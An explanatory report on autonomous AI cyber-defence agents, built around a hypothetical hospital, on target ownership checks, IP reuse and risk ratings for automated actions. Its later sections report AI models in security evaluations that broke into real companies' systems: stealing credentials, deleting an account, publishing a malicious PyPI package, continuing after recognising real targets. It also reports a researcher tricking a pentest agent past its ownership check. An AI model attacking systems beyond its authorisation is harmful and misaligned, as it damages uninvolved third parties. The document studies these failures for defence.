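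The agent can block traffic from the small firm's server without approval, but it needs approval to redirect that traffic to a fake server. Blocking stops the attack at once, while redirecting mainly produces information about the attacker, which can wait a few minutes. Redirecting also creates a risk that a genuine user might type real patient details into the fake server.

The safeguard forbids reading the small firm's logs because the agent would have to break in to get them. If the firm hands them over, it has consented, and the logs count as allied. The safeguard also forbids entering the attacker's own machines because their owner hasn't consented, though whether that is too strict is a separate question.

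### Damage inside the hospital's own network

An agent that never leaves a hospital's own systems can still do serious harm. Bedside monitors often send heart rates and oxygen levels over the network to a screen at the nurses' station. Suppose one monitor starts contacting an unknown address, and the agent disconnects all thirty monitors on the ward from the network. Each monitor still shows its readings and sounds its alarm at the bedside, but the screen at the nurses' station goes blank. If the heart rhythm of a patient in a closed side room changes, staff may not hear the alarm in time to help.

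The hospital had authority over all thirty monitors, so a rule that only limited which systems the agent could act on would have allowed every isolation. In Professional Security's *Cyber Shield comments*, Rik Ferguson of the security company Forescout warns that a wrong defensive action in medical and industrial systems can be as disruptive as the attack. He favours AI defence in general and thinks it is strongest at spotting and sorting threats.

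Power companies handle a similar danger by setting different rules for the network and the machinery. According to Yazdinejad and colleagues, automated responses typically stay at the network level, and a human has to authorise any change to physical switches or to the logic of the relays that protect the grid. That boundary works less well on a ward, because the remote alarm travels over the network. The hospital could tell its agent to block only the unknown address, which would keep the monitors connected to the nurses' station, but an infection might then spread from one monitor to the next while staff investigate.

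An attacker can also cause this kind of damage on purpose by triggering the defence. Every packet of internet traffic carries a source address, which the sending computer fills in, and a dishonest sender can fill in somebody else's. Some internet providers filter out such fakes, but not all do. Suppose the agent blocks any address that sends more than a thousand connection requests a minute:

1. The attacker sends the hospital two thousand requests that carry the address of the patient-records service.
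2. The agent counts them and blocks that address at the firewall.
3. Doctors and nurses can no longer open their patients' records.

The attacker has not broken into anything, and the agent has acted only on the hospital's firewall.

A better rule would count completed connections. To open an ordinary web connection, two computers exchange three short messages, and the second goes to the sender address on the first. An attacker who faked that address normally never receives the reply, so they can't complete the connection. Attackers could still shut out legitimate users in other ways. Mobile phone companies often put many customers behind one address, so an attacker using the same company as the hospital's nurses could get the nurses blocked without faking anything. An attacker who knows the doctors' usernames could also type wrong passwords until the system locks the doctors out.

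The hospital can give its agent a list of addresses that it may not block without approval, beginning with the records service. But if an intruder takes over the records service and attacks from there, the agent can't block that address until a human approves.

### Rating the risk of an automated action

Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, set out a way to rate these risks in *One does not simply defend agentically* (September 2026). He argues that attackers mostly face technical problems with a clear sign of success, such as whether an exploit works. Defenders often have no such sign. If the hospital blocks an address and the alerts stop, the attacker may have given up or may have switched to a quieter method.

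Mistakes also hurt defenders more than attackers, because defenders work on live systems. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports two of Chismon's examples: a patch that takes down the encrypted connection staff use to reach the network from outside, and a firewall rule that breaks a business function. Chismon concludes that a human has to weigh each action and answer for it, and that defenders therefore can't use AI as freely as attackers do.

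The NCSC's framework rates a defensive action by its reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. On a plain reading, isolating one office workstation scores well on all five, because it affects one machine, interrupts one person's work, affects no critical system, has a predictable result and takes a minute to reverse. Isolating the thirty monitors is just as easy to reverse, since staff only have to reconnect them, but it scores badly on reach, impact and criticality. A hospital that averaged the five ratings might let easy reversal offset the danger to patients. It would be safer to require human approval whenever any one rating is very bad.

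Ownership is not one of the five factors, so the framework can't replace a limit on targets. An agent could break into the small firm's server, read one harmless file and leave, and the action might still rate as low risk.

According to ITPro, the safest actions to automate are often those that advise a human and don't touch a system directly. For the rest, Chismon wants research on how to prove that an apparently low-risk action is in fact low-risk. He asks whether AI could analyse traffic logs and show conclusively that an organisation knows every route by which clients connect, which would have helped with the patch that cut off the laboratory. Logs from the past fortnight would show a laboratory that connects every few minutes but could miss a clinic that connects once a month. He also asks whether AI could take a program apart and list every network call it could ever make. Chismon regards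 safe autonomous defence as an unsolved problem and tells organisations not to wait for it.

His own agency is nevertheless planning for it. Under the NCSC's Cyber Shield programme, agents would work across government and critical industries, each under the authority of the organisation whose systems it defends. ITPro's *The NCSC wants to build an AI-powered 'Cyber Shield'* describes plans that include automatically blocking known malicious domains on a national scale. Each block would be easy to reverse, but its reach matters a great deal because a mistaken one could cut off a legitimate site for many organisations at once.

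The ratings can also determine how much independence an agent gets for each kind of action. Sarjakivi and Moilanen, in *Evaluation of AI Agent Accelerated Cyber Operations Planning*, compare this to delegating work to a junior colleague. Before handing over a decision, a manager considers how much error and delay the task can tolerate, what harm a wrong choice would do, and whether other controls could limit the damage. They draw on a five-level scale, from an AI that only advises to one that decides without a human, and they want an experienced person to adjust the level as the situation changes. The hospital's agent might read logs and isolate office workstations on its own, patch servers only after approval, and only recommend actions that involve bedside monitors.

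Their experiment offers some support for setting the level separately for each decision. They had AI agents write defence plans for the scenario of Locked Shields 2025, a NATO exercise in which 17 teams defended a fictional country, and compared the plans with the teams' own reports. Three experienced team leaders also scored the plans. The best agent design got 7 out of 10 overall, which the researchers judged too low for autonomous operations. With GPT-5, that design earned full marks for choosing what to defend. But the agents proposed teams that were on average 85% smaller than the real ones. Smaller teams aren't always worse, since the strongest human teams were also below average size, and newer models may plan better than the 2025 models in the study. Still, an organisation that looked only at the overall score would miss how much the agents' reliability varied between decisions.

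## How to establish whose system a target is

The hospital's permission sorts systems into owned, allied, third-party and attacker's, but machines on a network aren't labeled that way. When the agent is about to act, it usually has only a numerical internet address, or a name that leads to one. It needs target provenance, meaning evidence of whose system that address or name leads to at that moment. Most of the available evidence can be accurate even when the agent is about to attack a stranger's system.

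### What each kind of evidence proves

Five regional registries keep public records of which organisation holds each block of internet addresses. For a machine in the hospital's data centre, the record might name the hospital, but it often names the hospital's internet provider. For the rented cloud account, it names the cloud provider, which rents out many addresses, some for only minutes at a time. A record therefore shows who can assign an address, but rarely who is using it today. It is more useful for catching mistakes. If the record for a supposed office workstation names a foreign telephone company, the hospital's inventory is probably wrong.

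Domain names have registration records too, but privacy rules and proxy services now hide many of the owners. Thottungal Valapu, Jonker and colleagues (2026), in *Zombies in Alternate Realities*, found it impractical to detect changes of owner from them. Certificate issuers and scanning services instead test whether somebody controls the name:

1. The service gives the hospital a long random code.
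2. The hospital publishes the code in its domain name system (DNS) records, which translate names into addresses, or in a file at an agreed place on its web server.
3. The service looks for the code from outside and accepts the hospital's claim if the code is there.

Nobody could have guessed the code, so passing the control test shows that the person asking could change the DNS records, or write to the web server, at that time. That person might be an employee, a contract web designer or a thief. *Domijn* (Van Hove, van der Ham-de Vos and van Rijswijk-Deij, 2026) examined how the ten most popular sellers of Dutch domain names guard against takeovers, and found that a takeover could do as much damage as ransomware. If a thief took over the hospital's domain, the thief would pass the control test and the hospital would fail it.

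A certificate is a signed file that ties a domain name to a cryptographic key. According to Thottungal Valapu and colleagues, about 95% of the certificates in public logs are domain-validated, which means the issuer checked only that the applicant controlled the name. If a server presents such a certificate and proves that it holds the matching secret key, this shows that somebody who controlled the name obtained the certificate, perhaps months ago, but not who owns the machine.

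For rented systems, the cloud provider's inventory is better evidence, because the provider assigns the addresses. The agent can query it for the machines and addresses that the hospital's account holds right now. The inventory doesn't show what the contract lets the hospital do to those machines, and the agent can check only the accounts it knows about. If a research department opened an account on a manager's credit card, the agent will mistake its servers for a stranger's and leave them alone, which harms no outsiders but leaves the servers undefended.

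The hospital can also install a program with a secret key on each machine it manages. Before acting, the agent sends a fresh random number, the program signs it with the key, and the agent verifies the signature. A valid signature shows that the key is in use now and that someone with administrator access once installed it. But virtual machines often start from a copied disk image, so a key stored in the image can end up on a hundred machines, including one that a contractor copied for his own use. A security chip that never releases its key prevents such copying, but a laptop that the hospital sold without erasing it will still produce valid signatures for its new owner.

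None of this evidence shows that anyone has agreed to an operation. For that, the agent needs a signed authorisation. *Calibrated Decision Models for Autonomous Penetration-Testing Harnesses* (dos Santos, 2026) describes one that software can check. It is a signed digital token that lists the permitted machines, address ranges and web pages, the most intrusive action allowed, the period of validity and the operator. The testing software checks every action against the token before it runs, and nothing during the test can widen the token's scope.

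A valid signature shows that whoever holds the signing key approved that exact list, but not that this person had the right to approve it or that the listed addresses are the intended ones. If the laboratory's director mistypes one digit, the agent has a properly signed authorisation to attack a stranger's system. The hospital therefore needs the signed document to establish permission, and separate evidence that the address leads to the machine the director meant.

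### How an address can lead to the wrong system

Mobile companies, and often broadband companies, put many customers behind one address because addresses of the older type, IPv4, are scarce. *Detecting and Characterizing Massively Shared IP Addresses* (Hsu, Pearce and colleagues, 2026) measures how common this is using hourly request counts from a large content delivery network, a company that delivers websites from servers around the world. One household's traffic is erratic, but the combined traffic of many households follows a smooth daily wave. The paper labels an address "massively shared" if a 24-hour wave is the strongest pattern in its traffic and the three strongest waves together account for more than 70% of the variation.

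By that test, 1.6% of active IPv4 addresses were massively shared in July 2025, but they produced 41.1% of the IPv4 requests. Tests on known single-subscriber addresses suggested that each massively shared address served at least 50 to 100 subscribers. The method is designed to exclude doubtful cases, so the true figures are probably higher. It detects people who share an address to browse the web, and can't show how many websites share a server's address.

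Suppose a nurse lets the hospital's agent scan her phone, and the inventory lists the phone under its last IP address. A scan of that address would reach the mobile company's equipment, which her phone shares with hundreds of others. The hospital would do better to identify phones by a key stored in each phone's work profile.

Content delivery networks create a similar problem for websites. If the hospital's public site uses one, the site's name leads to a server that also handles other companies' sites. That server can present a valid certificate in the hospital's name, and the control test will succeed, even though the machine belongs to the delivery network. If the network's terms allow, the agent can test the hospital's web pages through this server, because requests for those pages can pass through to the hospital's own web server. But scanning the address for other open services would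 test the delivery network's equipment.

Cloud addresses can also change hands quickly. *Secure IP Address Allocation at Cloud Scale* (Pauley, Domico and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research which found that Amazon Web Services (AWS) picked free addresses almost at random and waited only 30 minutes before reassigning a released one. *Measuring and Mitigating the Risk of IP Reuse on Public Clouds* (2022) explored what an attacker could gain from this. Penn State reports that the researchers rented over 3 million servers in 101 days and received 1.5 million different addresses, so each address came up about twice on average. They recorded only unsolicited traffic, some of it potentially meant for earlier tenants.

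The hospital's agent could make the same mistake as those senders and send an exploit to an address that now belongs to a stranger. The hospital can avoid much of this risk by reserving its addresses. *Cloud Squatting* explains that a reserved address stays with an organisation until the organisation explicitly releases it, whereas an ordinary one can pass to a stranger automatically. The hospital can also bring addresses it already holds into the cloud.

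Domain records can outlast the machines they point to. Suppose the hospital closes a server it rented for a vaccination campaign but forgets to delete the campaign's name from its DNS records. The name still belongs to the hospital and passes the DNS test, but it now leads to the server of whoever rents the address. According to *Cloudy with a Chance of Cyberattacks* (2024), one study found 13,532 potentially vulnerable domains of this kind, and a later one found about 10,000 subdomains with stale records among the million most popular domains.

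Earlier studies generally sent probes to cloud addresses and counted a record as stale if nothing answered. This test is a poor guide for a defensive agent because, if the address now belongs to a new tenant, that tenant's server will answer. The hospital should probably look for stale records among its old servers first. Pauley and colleagues assume in their model that stale settings last longer for addresses a customer held longer, since people tend to configure long-lived servers by hand, and they found some support for this in real data.

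An agent that starts at a correct address can still end up on someone else's system, because a web server can redirect it to another site. A hospital's appointments page might redirect to a booking company, and an agent that followed the redirect during a test would start attacking that company. The agent has to treat every redirect as a new target and check whose system it is before continuing.

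Forwarded ports are harder to notice. A port is a numbered entrance on a machine, and an administrator can set one to forward everything it receives to another machine. Jones, Dziemian and colleagues (2026), in *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents*, point out that an address that appears to be the user's own computer can therefore lead to someone else's live server. Conversely, a user can make a famous website's name lead to a harmless test copy on his own machine.

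Suppose a hospital engineer has forwarded a port on a hospital server to the vendor's records service. The registration record, the cloud inventory and the signed list of addresses would all correctly identify the hospital's server, but an exploit sent to that port would hit the vendor's server. To catch the mistake with a file test, the agent has to request the file through the same port it is about to attack. The test would then fail, because the vendor's server wouldn't have the hospital's file.

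The hospital's inventory can contain any of these errors, because each entry records what somebody believed when they last updated it. Even if nobody makes a mistake, when staff review the whole list every three months, the average entry is about six weeks old.

### Why controlling a name doesn't give permission

The holder of a domain can point its names at any machine without asking the machine's owner. The hospital could create a name, point it at the small firm's hijacked web server, and pass the DNS test for that name without gaining any authority over the server.

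The file test is harder to pass because the hospital would have to put a file on the firm's server. But an intruder could do that, as could a customer whose hosting package includes file uploads, and neither has the authority to consent to an attack on the server.

Commercial scanning services tend to treat control of a domain name as permission to test it. Snyk's *Verify domain ownership* says verification proves both that customers own the domain and that they are authorised to run tests. Pensar's *Verifying Domains* says that proving control "authorizes Pensar to perform security testing". F5's *Verify Application in Web App Scanning* limits tests to applications on domains the customer owns, and accepts a DNS record, an uploaded file or, in some cases, manual verification as proof.

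AWS sells an AI agent that carries out break-in tests. According to AWS's *Enable an application domain for penetration testing*, customers can verify a domain with the DNS or file test, and either one automatically covers every name under that domain. Suppose the hospital gave the vendor's records service a name under the hospital's domain, as customers of hosted software often do. Once the hospital verifies its domain, the records service also counts as verified, although only the vendor can permit an exploit test there.

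Snyk would catch this case only by chance. Its DNS test doesn't work on a name that is an alias for another, as hosted services' names often are, but Snyk then suggests other methods, such as placing a file on the website.

For tests inside a private network, AWS checks that the name resolves to an address in a range reserved for private use. Any organisation can use those ranges internally, so the partner laboratory's machines may well have such addresses too. If the hospital's agent can reach them over the direct connection, it can't tell from a private address whose machine it has found.

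AWS's terms separate control of a system from permission to test it. Customers are responsible for having authorisation to test every system that a test may affect. Those who have permission but can't complete the ownership check can explain their case to AWS's support staff and ask for manual verification. This review addresses permission more directly than the ownership check does, because a person considers the customer's authority, though the evidence may be little more than the customer's own account. AWS can't rely on its own inventory to establish ownership, because it also offers the agent for rival clouds and for machines on customers' own premises (AWS, 2026).

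In bug-bounty programmes, organisations pay outsiders to report security flaws. Each organisation publishes a list of systems that outsiders may test and usually says which methods are forbidden. The published list is the owner's consent, so testers don't have to prove that they control the systems. The list can also permit one kind of test and exclude another, which a code in a DNS record can't do.

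These lists can still include other people's machines. An organisation may list every name under its domain, forgetting that some of them point to suppliers' systems. Many programmes exclude suppliers' systems in their rules, but the tester then has to recognise them. The hospital could combine the two approaches by having the laboratory sign a list of systems and permitted tests, then requiring a technical check of where each name leads.

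### The gap between checking and acting

A correct check can be out of date by the time the agent acts. Thottungal Valapu and colleagues measured this problem in services that verify control of a domain and keep relying on the result. They used daily lists of active domains, daily DNS lookups and registration data to work out when each domain had lapsed. They counted a link as stale if the domain had lapsed after the link was created, even if a new owner had since registered the domain.

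| What the link connects to a domain | When the service checks control | Stale links |
|---|---|---|
| Publisher's name in Maven Central, a library of Java software | Once | 15.2% |
| Cryptocurrency wallet, older method | Once | 23.8% |
| Cryptocurrency wallet, newer method | At every use | None, by design |
| Website certificate for a newly registered domain | When issuing each certificate, which then expires | About 2.7% |

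These rates don't measure how often a hospital's inventory would be wrong. The links cover very different groups of domains, and newly registered domains are unusually likely to disappear, so the rate for all certificates is probably below 2.7%. But the method misses stale links when an owner sells a domain without letting it lapse. The two wallet methods make the fairest comparison because they belong to the same service. Since late 2025, more than 10,000 links under the newer method have lost their DNS record and stopped working, all of which would have stayed in place under the older method.

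Expiry dates help, but the median stale certificate in the study still outlasted its domain by 75 days, and issuers revoked only 4.3% of stale certificates early. Let's Encrypt, a large free issuer, plans to cut its standard certificate lifetime from 90 days to 45 by early 2028, and industry rules will limit all website certificates to 47 days by 2029. These shorter lifetimes would roughly halve the problem for certificates, but they would not help an agent decide whether to attack a cloud address that can change hands in half an hour.

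A target's ownership can also change during a long test. AWS expects most runs of its testing agent to finish within 16 hours, but researchers observed a delay of only 30 minutes before its cloud reused an IP address. IANS's *Researcher Manipulates AWS AI Pentester Beyond Authorized Targets* (2026) reports that in July 2026 a researcher got the agent to test websites outside his control by confusing its ownership check. IANS's advisers recommend reconfirming ownership before every target and action.

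The reuse delay suggests how often an agent should check who holds an address. If the provider's inventory shows at 2:00 that the hospital holds an address, and the provider waits at least 30 minutes after a release before reassigning it, no stranger can have the address before 2:30. An agent that checks every ten minutes, and stops when a check fails, would therefore stop before the next tenant could get the address. This works only if the inventory is up to date and the delay stays the same. The 30-minute figure comes from researchers' observations, so the hospital shouldn't rely on it unless the provider promises it in writing.

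When a target is identified by a domain name, the agent should look up the address, check it, and pass that same address to its attack tool. If the tool looks up the name again, it may get a different address that the agent hasn't checked. The agent should keep using the checked address until the DNS record expires or the server sends a redirect, and then repeat the check.

For a planned test, the hospital can often keep the target from changing. It can reserve the cloud address and forbid staff to release it until the test ends, and the laboratory can agree not to move its server during the Sunday test. These arrangements don't help much in an emergency, when the agent has to act on whatever machine is infected.

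Checking before every action also makes the agent depend on the systems it checks against. An attacker who knocked out the hospital's inventory could stop the agent from isolating infected machines. The hospital could let the agent use a recent result, perhaps an hour old, to isolate an office workstation in the data centre, because such workstations rarely change owner. An exploit test on a rented address can wait until the inventory is working again.

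### How many wrong targets to expect

A low error rate can still produce many mistakes when an agent acts on a lot of machines. Suppose each entry in the hospital's inventory has a 0.1% chance of being wrong, and the agent acts on 5,000 entries:

expected errors = 5,000 × 0.001 = 5

chance of at least one error = 1 − (1 − 0.001)^5,000 ≈ 99.3%

The 0.1% figure is an illustration, but even a much better inventory would leave some risk. The hospital would need an error rate of about one in 500,000 to keep the chance of hitting even one wrong machine below 1%.

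The 99.3% figure assumes that errors are independent, so that one wrong entry makes no other entry more likely to be wrong. Real errors often come in groups, as when the hospital gives up a block of addresses and nobody updates the list. Suppose the 5,000 entries form 100 blocks of 50, and each block has a 0.1% chance of being entirely wrong. The expected number of wrong entries is still five, but the chance of at least one falls to 9.5%. When a block is wrong, however, the agent attacks at least 50 machines that aren't the hospital's.

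Suppose a second check catches 99% of wrong entries, whatever made them wrong. The chance that an entry is wrong and the check misses it is then 0.001 × 0.01, or one in 100,000. Over 5,000 entries, the expected number of errors drops to 0.05 and the chance of at least one drops to about 4.9%.

This only works if the second check doesn't fail for the same reason as the first. A DNS test and a domain-validated certificate look like two pieces of evidence, but both depend on control of the name, so a thief who has taken over the domain can obtain both. If a tenth of the wrong entries fool both checks, and the second check catches 99% of the rest, most of the benefit disappears:

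| Checks on 5,000 entries | Expected errors | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory alone, independent errors | 5 | 99.3% |
| Inventory alone, errors in blocks of 50 | 5 | 9.5% |
| Second check, failing for unrelated reasons | 0.05 | 4.9% |
| Second check, a tenth of errors fool both | 0.55 | 42% |
| Second check, half of errors fool both | 2.5 | 92% |

Except in the row on blocks, these figures assume that errors on different machines are independent. For rented servers, a better pair of checks would be the cloud provider's current inventory and a key on the machine. An address that has been reassigned to a new tenant would fail both, and a copied disk image that passed the key check would normally fail the inventory check.

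A second check will also reject some machines that do belong to the hospital. If it wrongly rejects 1% of the hospital's 5,000 machines, the agent will leave about 50 alone until a person has looked into each one. During a routine test, this takes a technician a morning, but during an attack, one of those 50 could be the infected machine.

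## How AI agents judge targets whose owner is unclear

When the inventory and the keys can't confirm who owns the machine at an address, a hospital under attack might let the agent decide. A language model can read the pages a server returns and infer the owner from clues such as a company's name or a login screen. This inference helps only if it is usually right when the other evidence fails, and tests and accidents in 2026 suggest that it often isn't.

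A model's "belief" here means what it writes about the target, either in its reasoning between actions or in answer to a question. Its actions don't always match what it writes, so researchers also change the evidence it sees and check whether its behaviour changes.

### How eight models read a website

Jones and colleagues think an agent should examine a target before deciding whether to attack. It would look at the site's pages and certificate, work out what kind of system it has reached, and weigh that with what the user has said. They found that most models decide from the request alone, particularly from the web address in it.

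One proposal divides targets into three classes. Red targets are government, healthcare, power grid and transport systems, which an agent should always refuse to attack. Green targets are obvious practice systems, which it may always attack. All other targets are yellow, meaning the decision depends on context, and the proposal places most of today's security work in this class.

These classes sort targets mainly by the harm an attack could do, regardless of who owns them. The hospital's own records server would be red, so the agent would have to refuse a test that the hospital was entitled to order. Jones and colleagues worry that an agent can't reliably verify a user's claim to be authorised. Their red class therefore suits a public AI service, where anyone can claim to work for a hospital, better than it suits an agent whose permission somebody has already checked.

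Their experiment had three levels of realism:

| Level | What the agent faced | What it had to do |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | A bare dummy page, under a local address or a real organisation's name | Find and exploit a flaw |
| Medium | A real organisation's website with a flawed page added, under either kind of address | Find and exploit a flaw within a stated scope |
| Hard | A real website, unaltered | Study one feature and plan a test, without attacking |

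The flawed pages ran on the researchers' own machines. Each of the eight models tried each challenge five times, for a total of 800 medium-level runs under real names. A model examined the target and then refused in only 18 of those runs. GPT-5.2 refused 62% of the time, but just 13 of its refusals came after it looked at the site.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused every dummy page that carried a real organisation's name at the easy level, but never refused at the medium level, where the sites were far more convincing. This seems backwards, but the medium instructions, unlike the easy ones, described a formal assessment with a scope and rules, so the experiment can't separate the effect of realism from the effect of official-sounding wording.

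When the researchers asked the models afterwards why they had complied, the stated scope was among the most common reasons given. This suggests that the wording influenced them, though such explanations are weak evidence. At the hard level, 69% of the explanations included a defensive purpose that nobody had mentioned.

The figure of 18 in 800 also assumes that refusing was right. A human tester with a written scope would often go ahead, having checked who signed it. For an agent that has to work out whose system it has reached, a second measurement is more useful. The researchers stopped each run after the agent had fetched its first page and asked the model whether the site looked live or like a test copy. Every site at the medium and hard levels was live. Four of the eight models recognised this as follows:

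| Model | Unaltered site | Altered site, real name | Altered site, local address |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Codex | 98% | 98% | 7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 95% | 85% | 2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 92% | 82% | 15% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 60% | 25% | 0% |

None of the other four did better than 2% with a local address. The last two columns make a fairer comparison than the levels do, because the pages and the form of the instructions stayed the same and only the address changed. The models based their judgments mostly on the address.

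Suppose half the local addresses that the hospital's agent meets lead to genuine test copies, and half lead through a forwarded port to somebody's live system. Suppose also that Claude Opus 4.5 always recognises a real test copy. It calls 98% of the live systems test copies too, so when it gives that verdict:

chance of a test copy = (0.5 × 1) / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.98) ≈ 50.5%

The hospital would have estimated 50% before asking the model. The model's opinion adds almost nothing when the address is misleading, which is when the hospital most needs a second opinion.

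Recognising a live site didn't lead to refusal either. Claude Opus 4.5 identified 95% of the unaltered sites as live and refused none of those tasks, although the tasks required only a plan. The study covers websites and models from American companies, and all the models ran in the same agent software. Several of the developers have since released newer models.

### Real companies mistaken for parts of an exercise

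In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during a test, Anthropic searched 141,006 runs of its own security tests for similar incidents. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026), published on 30 July, describes six runs in which Claude models broke into real systems belonging to three organisations. Anthropic had managed to contact two of them by then, and neither had noticed the break-ins.

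All six runs were capture-the-flag exercises built by the security firm Irregular, in which the player must break into a system to find hidden data. The instructions told each model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the internet open. The instructions did not limit where the model could look.

In four of the runs, the fictional company that Claude Opus 4.7 had to attack shared its name with a real website. After failing on its assigned target, the model looked for anything else belonging to the company and found the real website. It took passwords and reached a database holding several hundred rows of live data. In the most aggressive run, it also deleted a user's account.

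During an exercise, Claude Mythos 5 found instructions for the fictional company's staff to install software that didn't exist. The model published a malicious package under that name on PyPI, the public library from which most Python software comes. The package was online for less than an hour and ran on 15 real systems. Anthropic thinks all 15 belonged to security companies that install new packages to inspect them. One system leaked its credentials, and the model used them to get into that company's live database.

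The remaining run involved a research model that the company doesn't plan to release. Its assigned target shut down automatically after 24 hours, and the model searched for it. It scanned about 9,000 targets, mistook real machines near its old target for other competitors' machines, and broke into one company's application.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published on 9 September, added a fourth incident that the first search had missed, bringing the total to seven runs. In January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally knocked its own target offline. It tried to end the task, but a fault in the test software kept it running, and it tried seven more times. It then broke into a stranger's machine and read one person's private information. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious.

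OpenAI (2026) reports a similar case at the same test provider. A fictional target's name again matched a real domain, and OpenAI's model exploited a basic weakness in the real website, then found and used credentials for it. This model had also been told that it had no internet access, whereas in the UK AI Security Institute's test the access was deliberate.

A matching name is poor evidence of who owns a target, but both companies' models acted on one. The hospital's agent could make the same mistake if it searched for "St Mary's" and found another hospital with that name.

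### False belief, doubt and knowing breach

An agent that attacks a stranger's system may wrongly believe that the target is permitted, may doubt this and see a fair chance that the target is forbidden, or may conclude that the target is forbidden and attack anyway. Better evidence about targets would help with false beliefs, and a rule to stop and ask would help with doubt, but neither would do much about an agent that knowingly attacks a forbidden target.

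Whether a target is real is a separate question from whether it's permitted. Every machine the hospital's agent meets at work is real, including all those it may test. So a model that recognises a live system hasn't yet recognised a forbidden one. The four models answered the two questions differently:

| Model | Was the target real? | Was it permitted? | How the attack ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early Claude Opus 4.6 | Mostly took it for part of the exercise | Assumed so | The model used up its budget |
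| Claude Opus 4.7 | Yes | Assumed so | The website stopped responding |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Considered it, then decided it was simulated | Only if simulated | The session ran out of time |
| Internal research model | At first no, later yes | No, once it recognised a real company | The model stopped |

Anthropic tested how firm these beliefs were by replaying parts of the runs, sometimes inserting a question or new evidence. The replays are imperfect because each starts with harmful steps already taken and another model simulates some of the responses.

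Claude Opus 4.7 said in 89% of its answers that it was attacking a real company, and in 75% that it had authorisation. When the researchers asked for probabilities, it gave an average of 27% to a target built for the exercise, 47% to a real company taking part by arrangement, and 25% to a real company with no connection to the exercise. Even if those odds had been accurate, a model that attacked 100 such targets would have hit about 25 unconnected companies. The model held its false belief with considerable doubt, but its reasoning questioned ownership or authorisation in only 1.5% of replays.

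Whether the model acted depended more on whether it believed it had permission than on whether the site looked real. In the original scene, it acted against the real site in about 69% of replays. Adding a registration record for a long-established business, which made the site look even more real, left the rate at about 67%. A notice on the site forbidding access cut the rate to about 23%, and nearly all of the remaining activity was reading without altering anything. A firm note from the operator cut the rate to zero. This pattern looks more like a careless false belief that access was allowed than a knowing breach.

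When the researchers asked who exactly had granted the authorisation and whether it covered a real company's live system, the model conceded every time that it didn't cover one. These replies show that the model could work out that it lacked permission, but not that it had done so before it attacked. The question strongly suggested the answer, and Anthropic found that phrasing affected the replies.

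Claude Mythos 5 is a more troubling case. Early in its run, it wrote that uploading the package to the real PyPI would be a real attack and unacceptable, but it then convinced itself that the internet around it was simulated. Anthropic says the model took the 2026 date as a sign that the scenario was staged. When the researchers showed each piece of evidence separately to fresh copies of the model, the copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems, whereas the model had clearly labelled about 1% that way during the run.

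When the model was about to commit to the upload, stronger signs of a real system raised the share of replays in which it admitted that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead in about 45% of replays either way. A direct statement that the host was on the public internet stopped the upload by that route, although in 22% of replays the model then looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. Tools that examine a model's internal activity found possible signs of doubts it hadn't written down, but the company considers that evidence weak.

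The internal research model at least spent a long stretch testing whether the internet it had reached was real, but wrongly concluded that it was a complete replica. It reached the same conclusion in 75% of replays of that stretch. Much later, it saw a real company's name, declared the company out of scope and stopped.

When its instructions allowed it to end a broken task without penalty, it also quit in every replay within four turns of finding its target gone. The early Opus 4.6 kept trying to quit and couldn't. Together, these results suggest an easy precaution, which is to always let the hospital's agent report that it can't finish and never score that report as a failure.

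Under the permission rule, an action needs valid authority, so an agent that can't establish its authority must assume it has none. All four models instead treated a target as permitted until something proved it wasn't, and most required very strong proof.

### Was the fault in the test or in the model?

In July Anthropic judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure. An operational failure is a mistake in how people set up and ran the test. An alignment failure is one in the model's own conduct, when it does something its developers wouldn't want. The company's case went roughly like this:

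1. The instructions told the models that they had no internet access.
2. A model that trusts its instructions will take whatever it can reach for part of the exercise.
3. The exercise was to break in, and the models pursued no other goal.
4. So the models did what they had been asked to do, in a place where nobody meant them to be.

A closed network would have prevented every incident, and a sentence listing the permitted systems might have too. Kok Tin Gan, who runs a security firm, says in *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage* (Chan, 2026) that people who give an AI a goal and let it choose the method shouldn't be surprised when it goes outside the scope they had in mind.

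The argument explains how the attacks began better than why they continued. In all four Claude Opus 4.7 runs, the model eventually recognised that the website was real. By then it had found that its instructions were wrong about the internet, so it had good reason to doubt its other assumptions, including that it was allowed to attack anything it could reach. It continued even though it could see 433 people's accounts.

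Real companies do sometimes take part in exercises by arrangement, and this model mostly backed off when a notice forbade access. Someone defending the July view could cite both points, which narrow the fault to carelessness about permission rather than contempt for it. But that carelessness is still a serious fault in an agent whose main limit is whose systems it may touch, and most strangers' servers don't display a notice forbidding attacks.

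By September Anthropic had changed its explanation, and it now attributes the incidents to biased reasoning and recklessness in the models as well as to the open network. It also says it had relied too heavily on what the models said they believed. Each incident required both a network that let the model out and a model that then misjudged what it found, so fixing either one would have prevented it.

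This is still a company's assessment of its own models. METR, an independent AI evaluator, agreed in September to investigate the hacking, with access to transcripts and staff for an initial eight weeks. METR published a report on the company on 5 November, but The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that it concerns AI research and is separate from that investigation.

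### Why a few incidents can't rank the models

In July, only the newest of the three models stopped. Anthropic considered this pattern consistent with more advanced models behaving better, but warned that it needed more tests. That warning was justified, because one stop in one run is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true stopping rate anywhere from 2.5% to 100%.

The replays put the rate near the bottom of that range. Starting from the moment at which the research model had originally stopped, it did so within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. If every ten actions gave it a fresh and independent chance of 5.5%, it would stop within 100 actions about 43% of the time:

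1 − (1 − 0.055)^10 ≈ 43%

If its decisions depend heavily on earlier ones, it might carry on indefinitely, and Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

The models also faced different exercises, which varied in the evidence and ways out they offered. When researchers put several models into the same scenes, the models' order changed from one scene to the next. Claude Opus 5 declined to take the next harmful step every time in the Mythos 5 scene but almost never in the research model's scene, so either result alone would have given a badly misleading picture of its behavior.

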